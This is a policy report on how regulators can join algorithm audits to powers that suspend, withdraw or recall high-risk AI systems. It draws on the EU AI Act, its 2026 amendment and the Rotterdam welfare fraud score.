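# Algorithm audit bodies and the power to suspend high-risk AI systems: design options for national regulators

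## What an algorithm audit body does, and what it means to suspend a system

An algorithm audit is a structured examination of an AI system by someone who did not build it. The auditor compares the system with stated criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or a list of known harms, and reports a finding. An audit body is an institution that carries out audits, or that licenses and oversees the people who do. A suspension is an order that temporarily bans anyone from supplying or using a system until stated conditions are met. An audit finding does not itself change what people may lawfully do with a system, so a country that wants both audits and suspensions has to decide how a finding leads to a suspension.

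Most of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. The Act offers a detailed design, but its main duties for high-risk systems have not started yet, so they have no track record. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives their starting dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and welfare, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

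### High-risk systems and who answers for them

A high-risk AI system is one that a law subjects to strict requirements because its errors can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. This classification depends more on the system's purpose than on its capability.

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to flag welfare recipients for suspected fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' subjective assessments, to produce a score between 0 and 1. The city had about 30,000 people on welfare, and officials used the scores to help decide whom to investigate. The model did not itself cut anyone's benefits, but it would probably still have counted as high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services*,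 a page of worked examples, includes a similar tool that checks benefit applications for signs of fraud and passes suspicious ones to a human case handler. The Commission classes that tool as high-risk because a flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or a possible refusal.

A hiring filter reads CVs, ranks the applicants and gives a recruiter the top five. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify it as high-risk even though the recruiter may overrule it, because in practice the ranking is a primary input to the decision. Software that only schedules interviews or files incoming CVs in a searchable database is exempt. The draft came out in May 2026, and the final text is most likely to differ on borderline cases like these.

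Medical devices reach the high-risk class by a different route, through product safety law. *High-risk AI systems*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the EU legislation on the product must require an outside assessment before sale. The Medical Devices Regulation is one of 20 product laws on the relevant list. The AI must also be the product itself or a safety component of it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A feature that only adds convenience or improves performance does not serve a safety function just because it is part of a regulated machine.

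Two parties answer for such systems, the provider and the deployer. *Article 3*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the amended Act, defines the provider as the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. For the hiring filter, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The roles are less clear in Rotterdam. The consulting firm Accenture helped to build the model, but a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service for its own use under its own name also fits the definition of a provider. A city in that position could be both provider and deployer, which matters a good deal when someone wants to stop the system.

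### Internal, commissioned and independent audits

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the developer. In an internal (first-party) audit, the organisation that built the system examines it. In a commissioned (second-party) audit, the developer hires an outside firm. An independent (third-party) audit is carried out by someone with no contract with the developer, such as a regulator, university group, journalist or civil society organisation.

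Internal auditors can usually see everything, but they have a strong incentive to go easy on their employer. Commissioned auditors are somewhat more independent, but they may want the client to hire them again. Hartmann and colleagues warn of "audit washing", where the audit serves the client's interests. Independent researchers and journalists are free to be harsh, but they typically have little access to the data or the model, and sometimes have only documents to work from.

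The labels can also be misleading. EU law describes the work of a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state to assess systems before they are sold, as "third-party" assessment. But the provider hires the notified body and pays its fee, so by the contract test the assessment looks commissioned. A state inspector has no such contract, but Hartmann and colleagues do not consider the inspector genuinely independent when the state owns the system being examined. A municipal inspector examining the Rotterdam score would have had the same problem.

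Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe what aerospace certification expects of an audit: independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a recognised standard, and evidence at the same level as the fault. Testing one part, for example, will not find a danger that lies in how the parts work together. They also reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look at how a system's components, users and surroundings fit together. Nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised a method rather than applying an existing one. These documents cover only a narrow part of AI auditing, but the finding suggests that a legislator cannot order "an audit" and assume that everyone knows what to deliver.

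### A check before use, supervision during use, and the order to stop

Audits also differ in timing. Before anyone sells or uses a system, a conformity assessment checks that it meets the legal requirements. Depending on the system, either the provider or a notified body carries out this assessment. Once a system is on the market, a public authority, known as a market surveillance authority, is responsible for supervising and investigating it.

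A system that passes the first stage can still face action at the second. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the general EU law on policing products, authorities must take "due account" of an accredited assessor's certificates but are not bound by them. Under *Article 82* of the AI Act, even if a high-risk system complies with the whole Act, the authority must require the operator to remove any risk the system still presents to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

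A bad audit finding also does not stop a system by itself. In 2021, outside auditors with government backing examined Rotterdam's fraud score. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, they found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results. The city then chose to pause its model, which would have kept running if the city had ignored the findings.

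An order is a legal act that can take something away from a company, so the law requires safeguards that an audit report does not need. The European Parliament and Council's 2019 regulation requires an authority to state the exact grounds for an order, tell the company what remedies it has, and give it at least 10 working days to be heard first. In an urgent case, the authority may act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its action.

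### The ladder of measures

There are several steps between doing nothing and banning a system. They differ in how much they demand and in whether they affect copies that deployers are already running.

| Measure | What it requires | Copies already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The operator tells users about the risk | Keep running |
| Correction order | The operator fixes the fault by a deadline | Usually keep running, and need the fix too |
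| Restriction | Supply or use continues only for certain purposes, users or conditions | Keep running within the limits, if the order covers use |
| Suspension | Supply, use or both stop until stated conditions hold | Stop for the time being, if the order covers use |
| Withdrawal | No further copies reach the market | Keep running |
| Recall | Copies go back to the provider, or someone disables them or takes them out of service | Stop |
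| Permanent ban | Nobody may supply the system again | Stop only if the ban covers use or a recall comes with it |

Withdrawal stops further supply of a system but does not reach copies already in use. Suppose a vendor has sold its hiring filter to 200 employers when a regulator finds that it marks down women. Withdrawal would protect people applying to employers who would otherwise have bought the filter later. Protecting applicants to the first 200 would require a recall or an order that covers use. Withdrawal would do nothing about a one-off system like Rotterdam's, since no further copies were going to be supplied.

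In the European Parliament and Council's 2019 regulation, recall means getting a product back from its user, which works for physical goods. To suit software, the AI Act's definition adds taking a system out of service or disabling it. If the system runs on the provider's own servers, a recall may involve only switching it off there.

EU law has no single measure called suspension for high-risk systems in use, but a regulator can get a similar effect by other means. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that finds a risky system in breach first orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the authority must take provisional measures to prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. These measures are provisional in that other countries and the Commission may still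 object. They follow an evaluation and a missed deadline, whereas a provisional measure in the ordinary sense is a restriction imposed before an investigation is finished because waiting would be too dangerous.

The word "suspend" does appear in the duties of deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that has reason to think a system presents such a risk to inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and to suspend its own use of the system. The manager of a welfare office that relies on a faulty fraud score may therefore be the first person with a legal duty to stop using it.

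### Four ways to join an audit to a stop

Auditing a system and stopping it are separate powers because they require different judgments. An auditor judges whether the system meets a criterion. An official deciding whether to stop it must consider how bad the harm is, whether a milder measure would work, and what would happen in the meantime to the people who depend on it. For example, patients may still be better off with a scanner that misses one tumour in fifty than with no scanner.

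Separating audit from the power to suspend may also have a practical benefit, because people probably speak more freely to an auditor who cannot shut them down. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined central government's algorithms and recorded in *Aandacht voor algoritmes* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2021) that ministries had supplied all the information it asked for. A single courteous acknowledgement is weak evidence, but it is consistent with this view. The drawbacks of separation are delay and the risk that a finding reaches nobody with the power or the wish to act. Countries can make this trade-off in four ways.

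An audit body may have the power only to report its findings. The Dutch court's audit ended in conclusions and recommendations, and the Rotterdam auditors left the decision to the city. This design is the easiest to set up, and it works when the system's owner is willing to accept public criticism.

The audit body may recommend a stop to a regulator that has the power to order one. The effect of the recommendation then depends largely on whether the regulator must reply. The nearest EU example involves two regulators and no audit body. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, now also has sole charge of some AI systems, and national authorities can only ask it to act on them. Under the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's 2026 regulation, it has four months to say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. Four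 months is a long time for a dangerous system to stay in use, but the duty to reply with reasons is worth copying.

The body may order the suspension itself. Market surveillance authorities come closest to this. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists access to documentation, data sets and source code among their powers, alongside enforcement. However, the European Parliament and Council's 2019 regulation lets a member state route these powers through another public authority or require a court's approval. If a court must approve, the authority is in effect recommending a suspension rather than ordering it.

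Alternatively, the body's certificate may be a condition of use, so a system without one cannot legally be used and nobody has to issue an order. Medical devices that need a notified body's approval work roughly like this, except that the approval is a condition of sale. A lapsed certificate then blocks the sale of new copies but may leave existing ones in use, unless the law provides otherwise. High-risk systems do not always need a notified body's approval. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 regulation confirms that a manufacturer may rely on recognised technical standards instead where the product law allows it.

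One institution can hold more than one of these roles. Some systems supervised by the Commission's AI Office need an outside assessment before sale, and the same regulation makes the Commission responsible for that assessment. The AI Office can also take those systems off the market. This arrangement is quick, but after an accident the Commission has to judge a system that it was responsible for assessing.

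### The decisions a legislator has to make

1. Which systems need a check before use, and when may the provider do the checking itself?
2. Which authority supervises systems in use, and which steps of the ladder can it order?
3. Who carries out the audits: a public body, licensed private firms, or some mixture?
4. Who chooses and pays the auditor, and how does the auditor show that it is competent and impartial?
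5. What may the auditor see, and how much proof does a finding need before it can support an order?
6. On what grounds may someone suspend a system, who signs the order, does it cover copies already in use, and when does it lapse? The record of past suspensions bears most directly on this decision.
7. Who does what between the first alert and the return to service, including for the people whose benefits, job applications or diagnoses are waiting?

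## How the EU checks high-risk systems before they are used

Under the AI Act, providers carry out their own conformity assessments for most systems used in decisions about people, such as hiring filters and welfare fraud scores. Notified bodies mainly assess AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and, for now, biometric systems.

The procedure comes from product safety law. The provider classifies its system, builds it to meet the Act's requirements, and then either assesses the system itself or pays a notified body to do so. The provider then signs a declaration, adds the CE marking and, for most uses outside product law, registers the system in an EU database.

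### Classifying the system

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk either through the product safety laws listed in Annex I or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

The provider makes this classification, and nobody has to approve it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the exemption that a provider of an Annex III system can claim. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, and it must do one of four limited things:

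- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions without replacing a proper human review;
- prepare the ground for someone else's assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Rotterdam's fraud score would not have qualified, because it scored individuals on their personal traits.

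A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons, register the system, and share the reasons if an authority asks. The 2026 amendment shortened the register entry but kept the duty to register. Keeping the duty was probably right, because an authority has few other ways to learn that a provider has exempted itself.

### What the system has to satisfy

Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements. The vendor of a hiring filter would have to run a risk management process for as long as the filter is in use. In that process, the vendor would identify how the filter could harm applicants, design it to avoid those harms where possible, and test it against measures and thresholds set beforehand. The filter's data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the vendor must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The vendor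 must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, and give employers instructions that state the filter's accuracy and known limits. Recruiters must be able to understand the output, override it and halt the system. The filter must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and secure against attack.

The Act sets no numerical limit on how much more often a filter may reject women than men, or on how many tumours a scanner may miss. Accuracy must be "appropriate", and the provider must judge the remaining risk to be "acceptable". Two competent assessors could both read the law correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same filter. Technical standards are supposed to make such disagreements less likely.

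### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 provides two routes. Under the first, internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own quality management system, meaning its written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and data handling. It then checks its technical documentation against the requirements and confirms that its development of the system and its plans for monitoring it match the documentation. No outsider sees the documentation unless an authority later asks for it.

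Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for further evidence or tests. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate and then carries out periodic audits.

| System | Who assesses it before use |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
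| Biometric systems, if standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, when the notified-body route applies | The market surveillance authority, in place of the notified body |
| Systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections | The provider alone |
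| AI in a regulated product such as a medical device | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body |

Biometric systems here are those that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. They are the only Annex III systems that can need a notified body, and only while the standards are incomplete. Once a full set exists, a company that sells emotion-recognition software can follow the standards and assess its own product. Compulsory outside assessment of Annex III systems is therefore largely a stopgap, and a legislator who copies Article 43 would not guarantee an independent check on the most sensitive uses.

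For AI in products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law, which then also covers the AI requirements. Where a manufacturer can rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, the European Parliament and Council's 2026 regulation allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, covering all the AI requirements. Until such standards or a substitute exist, a manufacturer that could otherwise have assessed its own product will need a notified body because the product contains AI.

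The same regulation removes machinery from this system. An AI safety component in an industrial press will instead be subject to the EU's machinery regulation, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the remaining products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be reduced. Manufacturers benefit from following one rulebook, but protection may vary between sectors, depending on how well each set of rules carries over the original requirements.

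### Declaration, marking and registration

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for 10 years. By signing, it takes legal responsibility for meeting the requirements, even if a notified body has issued a certificate. It then adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software, and the notified body's number if one was involved.

Providers of Annex III systems also register themselves and the system in the EU database. Biometric, policing and migration systems used in law enforcement and border control go into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain authorities can see, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. Public authorities must also register their own use, and may not use an Annex III system that its provider has failed to register. This is one of the few rules in the Act under which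 a missing formality bars use without anyone having to order it.

Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. They describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. They must send the assessment to the market surveillance authority, but they do not need its approval. If these rules had applied in Rotterdam, the city would have had to put the risks to welfare recipients in writing before it scored anyone, but it could still have gone ahead.

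A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or a change in the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This is sensible, because otherwise every update would need a new assessment, but whether a change needs one then depends heavily on how broadly the provider words its plan.

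A market surveillance authority can also let a system into use while its assessment is still under way, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In urgent cases, the police may start using a system before asking for permission, which they can do during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results, according to Osborne Clarke's text. An ordinary suspension usually doesn't affect past outputs, so a legislator may want to add a similar duty to discard them where the outputs themselves do harm, such as a list of fraud suspects.

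### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, these organisations are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. If a system complies with a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's *Official Journal*, it is presumed under Article 40 to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Authorities can rebut this presumption. Providers do not have to use the standards, but those that don't must prove compliance by other means.

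The people who write the standards therefore have considerable influence over what the law requires in practice. An engineering committee could end up deciding how much bias is acceptable in a hiring filter. The European Ombudsman has looked into a complaint about the transparency of that committee's work and the range of experts on the committee, known as JTC 21. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before citing it, and cites it only if it accurately reflects the law.

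The standards are late. A timetable published by the Council of the European Union gives an original deadline of April 2025 and a revised one of August 2026, the month when the high-risk duties were then due to begin. Providers would have had no time to apply the standards. CEN and CENELEC responded by allowing a draft that does well in its public enquiry to skip the final formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. If the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry are not addressed until the next version, so a provider could gain the presumption of conformity by following a text with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

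The first standard came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for providers' quality management systems in any sector. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision on it.

A quality management standard covers how a company should organise its work. An assessor cannot use it to judge whether a given face-recognition system is accurate enough, and a company cannot rely on it alone to self-assess a biometric system, because that option depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15. If those standards are not available, the Commission can write common specifications instead, which give the same presumption of conformity.

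### Designating notified bodies

Each member state has a notifying authority that vets organisations that apply to become notified bodies and monitors them afterwards. An applicant states which kinds of AI system it can assess and attaches an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, other documentary evidence. Accreditation is an independent body's formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object to an accredited body and two months to object to any other. If nobody objects, the body can start work.

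The 2026 regulation added a list of competence codes, Annex XIV, to show what each body is qualified to assess. There are eleven codes for types of product, three for biometric systems and eight for the underlying technology, such as systems that process images or text. A body that wanted to assess tumour-detection software would combine the medical-device code with the one for images. This should help to prevent a firm that knows scanners but not machine learning from certifying both. The list is weakest for the newest technology, such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents share a single code with all other "emerging" techniques, so the code is little evidence that an assessor has ever tested an agent.

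Many future AI assessors already work as notified bodies under product law, and the European Parliament and Council simplified their designation in two ways. A body that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application and undergo one joint examination, if the product law offers such a procedure. A body that covers several product laws needs only one AI Act designation.

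The other is an 18-month transition period. From 27 July 2026, existing product-law bodies may assess high-risk AI without an AI Act designation if their earlier vetting covered independence, integrity and competence. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028. This deadline is awkward because it falls six months before the duties for AI in products start on 2 August 2028. In the regulation's recitals, the power itself lasts 18 months, but the operative article sets only a deadline to apply. A body whose application is still pending in spring 2028 may therefore not know whether it can issue certificates. A country that writes its own transition rules should state what happens to pending applicants.

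Member states have probably designated few bodies under the Act so far, though the number is unclear. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned after lawmakers agreed on the 2026 changes that designation might not begin until early 2027, because EU and national implementing rules had to come first. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. Team-NB has a reason to stress the difficulty, since its members would rather avoid a second designation, but the time is still short. The European Commission still lists guidelines on the designation procedure as planned.

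The AI Office supervises some AI systems itself, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It is responsible for any outside assessment of these systems, but Article 75(1e) requires the Commission to entrust the work to notified bodies. In practice this will mostly affect biometric systems, since national authorities generally supervise AI in regulated products. Under the ordinary procedure, the provider may choose any notified body. For systems the AI Office supervises, the Commission appears to choose the body and can take the work away immediately if the body performs badly, though the provider still pays it directly. Other countries could make much wider use of this arrangement, in which the provider pays the auditor but does not choose it.

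### How a certificate ends

A notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products and four years for Annex III systems. The body can extend it for further periods after a reassessment. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. It must give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

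A suspended certificate, like a lapsed one, should stop new sales, but existing copies of the system keep running until a deployer, the provider or a market surveillance authority acts. Article 45 requires the notified body to report the suspension to the notifying authority and the other notified bodies, but not to the market surveillance authority. In some countries one organisation may be both the notifying and the market surveillance authority, or the two may talk regularly. Elsewhere, the market surveillance authority might not hear about the suspension, even though it can stop the system. One sentence in national law could close this gap by requiring the notified body to tell the market surveillance authority on the same day.

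If a notified body no longer meets its own requirements, the notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, and the Commission can do so if the member state does not. The authority must then make the body cancel or suspend any certificates it should not have issued. After a withdrawal, sound certificates can remain valid for nine months, with possible extensions, if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. These rules protect hospitals and patients from losing a safe device because of a notified body's misconduct, but they work only if another qualified body exists and has time to take over.

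### The new dates and the systems that escape them

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 for AI in products. The 2026 regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone the rules on designating notified bodies, so member states can use the extra time to build capacity.

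The delay also widens an exemption for older systems. A system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, and the regulation's recitals apply this to the whole model, not just to copies already sold. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring filter in November 2027 could go on selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but there is no such deadline for systems sold to private employers. Most commercial software changes often, so many systems may lose the exemption over time. But the exemption also gives vendors a reason not to change an old design, even if that design is flawed.

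### The dispute over self-assessment

In 2022 Lilian Edwards, a scholar of internet law, criticised the draft AI Act for letting most high-risk providers certify their own systems and for giving the people affected by AI almost no role. Technology law scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung later argued that the final Act hands critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or means of redress. They doubt that methods designed for product safety can protect fundamental rights.

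The objection to self-assessment is strongest where the requirements are vague. A company assessing a lift can compare the braking distance with a number, but a company assessing its own hiring filter decides what level of bias is acceptable, designs and runs the test, and judges the result. It also loses money if the filter fails. Even an honest team that has spent two years on a product will tend to find a test with reassuring results more convincing.

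Defenders of self-assessment point to cost and to the shortage of assessors. An outside assessment costs money and takes months, which is harder on a start-up than on a large company. If the law required a notified body to assess every hiring and credit system when few bodies could do the work, providers would either wait in a queue or buy a hurried certificate from whoever was available. This argument is hard to answer for the next few years, but it is a much weaker reason to allow self-assessment permanently, because assessors will not train for work that no law requires.

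Another defence is that the provider remains liable. It signs the declaration, can be fined, and cannot shift the blame to an assessor. Liability works well when victims know they have been harmed. A patient may eventually find out that a scanner missed a tumour, but a job applicant will probably never learn that a filter ranked her sixth when the recruiter saw only the top five, so she can hardly sue.

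The remaining check is later supervision. Providers must keep their documentation for 10 years, and an authority can demand it and act on what it finds. Self-assessment followed by regular spot checks could well catch more than a single outside assessment before sale, particularly for systems that change after release. But this depends on authorities having enough staff to review the documentation. If they wait for complaints, they will give the least attention to systems whose harms are hardest to see.

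Outside assessment of these systems is also unproven. The provider pays the notified body, and both work from the same loosely worded requirements. Nobody yet knows how many faults a notified body would find that a provider would miss. For now, the sensible conclusion is that outside checks are most valuable where harm is serious and hard for its victims to see, which applies to hiring and welfare at least as much as to biometrics. The Act does not divide checks between providers and notified bodies on that basis.

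Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure, "or parts thereof", to the other Annex III uses without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The option to require only part of the procedure is useful because a hiring vendor could keep assessing its own risk management and security while an outside body checked just the data and the bias tests, at a fraction of the cost. No outside body can obtain a designation for that work today, because Annex XIV has no code for employment or welfare systems. The Commission would have to add the codes, and member states would have to find the assessors, before such a rule could take effect.

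## How the EU supervises systems in use and orders them off the market

Providers assess most hiring, welfare and credit systems themselves, so a market surveillance authority will usually be the first outsider to examine one, after it is in use. The authority can demand evidence, order the provider or deployer to fix a fault, and stop the system if they don't. Most of these powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on policing products such as toys and machinery. The AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems and adds powers over data and source code.

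### Which authority is in charge

The amended Act divides supervision by sector. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority that already oversees a regulated product normally supervises the AI in it too, so a medical-device regulator would supervise tumour-detection software. Financial supervisors cover AI that banks and insurers use in direct connection with financial services. Data protection authorities, or bodies with equivalent independence, cover AI used in policing, migration, courts and elections. Member states choose the authority for most of the remaining areas, including employment, education and welfare.

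This gives each authority a field that it understands, but one deployer may answer to several authorities. The financial supervisor oversees a bank's credit-scoring system, while the authority for employment systems probably oversees the bank's hiring filter, because hiring is not a financial service.

### What an authority can demand

Article 14 of the 2019 regulation lists powers that every member state must give its authorities. An authority can require documents, technical specifications and supply chain details, the last of which would show which employers had bought a faulty hiring filter. It can open an investigation without a complaint and inspect premises without notice. It can also buy a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. An inspector could pose as an employer, buy a licence for the filter, and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. Article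 74 of the AI Act lets authorities carry out inspections and sample tests remotely, which suits software that runs on a server in another country.

For high-risk systems, Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data sets, as far as the authority needs them for its work. The provider can give this access through a programming interface or another remote tool.

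The authority can obtain source code only if it gives reasons and needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and audits based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Testing first makes sense for machine learning, since a model's data and outputs usually reveal more about whom it ranks low than its code does. But a provider can delay access to the code by repeatedly suggesting further tests.

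The 2026 amendment also changed how other public bodies get the documentation that the AI Act requires. Under the new version of Article 77, an equality body investigating a hiring filter must ask the market surveillance authority for it, and the authority must, if necessary, obtain it from the provider or deployer without undue delay. The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly. Where it has no such power, an understaffed authority could now delay the equality body's investigation as well as its own.

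### From a complaint to an order

Suppose a rejected applicant complains in 2028 that a hiring filter scores women lower. The European Commission says authorities will accept complaints from any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach, so a trade union or rival vendor could complain too.

Under Article 79, if the authority has sufficient reason to think that the filter endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the filter complies with the whole Act. Because discrimination is a fundamental rights matter, the authority must also inform and cooperate with the national bodies that protect those rights.

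If the filter breaks the rules, the authority orders the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline. The vendor must take the necessary action on every copy it has supplied in the EU, including copies in countries whose authorities have not acted.

If the vendor does too little by the deadline, the authority must take provisional measures on its national market, such as a ban or a recall. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, describing the breach, the risk, the duration of the measures and the vendor's arguments. It must also indicate whether the fault lies in a harmonised standard, which is useful because the same fault could affect every product built to that standard.

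The other authorities and the Commission can then object. If none of them objects in time, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must also restrict the filter. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the first country's authority and the vendor under Article 81 and decides whether the measure was justified. If it was, all member states must act against the filter; otherwise, the first country must lift its measure.

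| Step | Time limit | If the system breaks a ban on a prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Authority evaluates the system | None | None |
| Authority hears the company | At least 10 working days, except in urgent cases | The same |
| Company corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | At most 15 working days, or less if a product law sets a shorter limit | The same |
| Other authorities or the Commission object | 3 months from notification | 30 days from notification |
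| Commission decides a dispute | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification |

An authority that allows the minimum hearing and the maximum deadline of 15 working days will need five weeks after finishing its evaluation to reach a provisional measure. It can go much faster. It could give the vendor 24 hours, for example, and in an urgent case it could act first and hear the vendor afterwards. The national measure takes effect while the other countries consider it, so women applying for jobs in the first country do not have to wait for the Commission, although women elsewhere may have to.

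The procedure is weakest at the evaluation, which has no deadline and will often be the slowest step. Article 79 gives the authority no express power to restrict the filter during the evaluation. If the risk is serious, Article 19 of the 2019 regulation requires the authority to ban the product, or to withdraw or recall it if nothing else would remove the risk. That provision is better suited to a scanner that could kill someone this week than to a filter that has been treating applicants unfairly for two years. A country designing its own procedure could set a time limit for the evaluation, or allow temporary restrictions on stated grounds until it is finished.

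These procedures do not apply to AI in regulated products if the product law already has equivalent ones. A regulator that wants to stop a faulty AI medical scanner will therefore mostly use medical-device law.

### Exempted systems, compliant dangers and missing paperwork

A provider may have avoided the high-risk requirements by claiming that its filter only does preparatory work for a human decision. Article 80 lets an authority that doubts such a claim re-examine it. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with all the requirements by a set deadline. If the provider does not comply, the authority can use the same provisional measures as under Article 79. The authority must also fine a provider that deliberately misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

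Authorities can look for suspicious exemption claims in the EU database, but the 2026 amendment made this harder. An entry for an exempted system still names the exemption the provider relies on, but the provider no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where the system is available. To see the reasons, an inspector must request them separately for each system.

Before an authority uses Article 82 against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, it must consult the relevant fundamental rights body. The Commission then reviews the national measure, with no fixed deadline. Article 82 does not specify what happens if the operator refuses to remove the danger, so the authority would have to rely on its general power under the 2019 regulation to ban, withdraw or recall a product when a risk persists.

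Article 83 sets out a separate procedure for formal faults, such as a missing CE marking or registration, a missing or incorrect declaration of conformity, or unavailable technical documentation. The authority first tells the provider to fix the fault. If the provider does not, the authority can restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the system without proving that it has harmed or endangered anyone. Orders under Article 83 are therefore the easiest to defend in court, but a provider can quickly correct its paperwork and leave a biased filter unchanged.

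Authorities can also intervene before a system is on sale, if the provider is testing it on real people. Under Article 76, they can suspend or end the test, or require the provider to change it. This is one of the few provisions in the Act that explicitly give an authority the power to suspend, and it applies at the stage when stopping is least disruptive.

### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happen, so that authorities don't have to wait for complaints. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

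The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The deadline is 15 days after it learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. Once informed, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches, because device law already covers deaths and injuries.

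This reporting system will probably work much better for physical accidents than for discrimination, because a provider may not notice that its filter breaks equality law until someone compares thousands of rankings. The provider must also decide for itself that a breach has occurred before reporting it, and few companies will be quick to conclude that about their own product.

### Systems that the AI Office supervises

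The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office sole charge, from 2 August 2026, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The AI Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. For example, it supervises a hiring assistant that a developer builds on its own model, but a national authority supervises a similar assistant that an independent vendor builds on that model.

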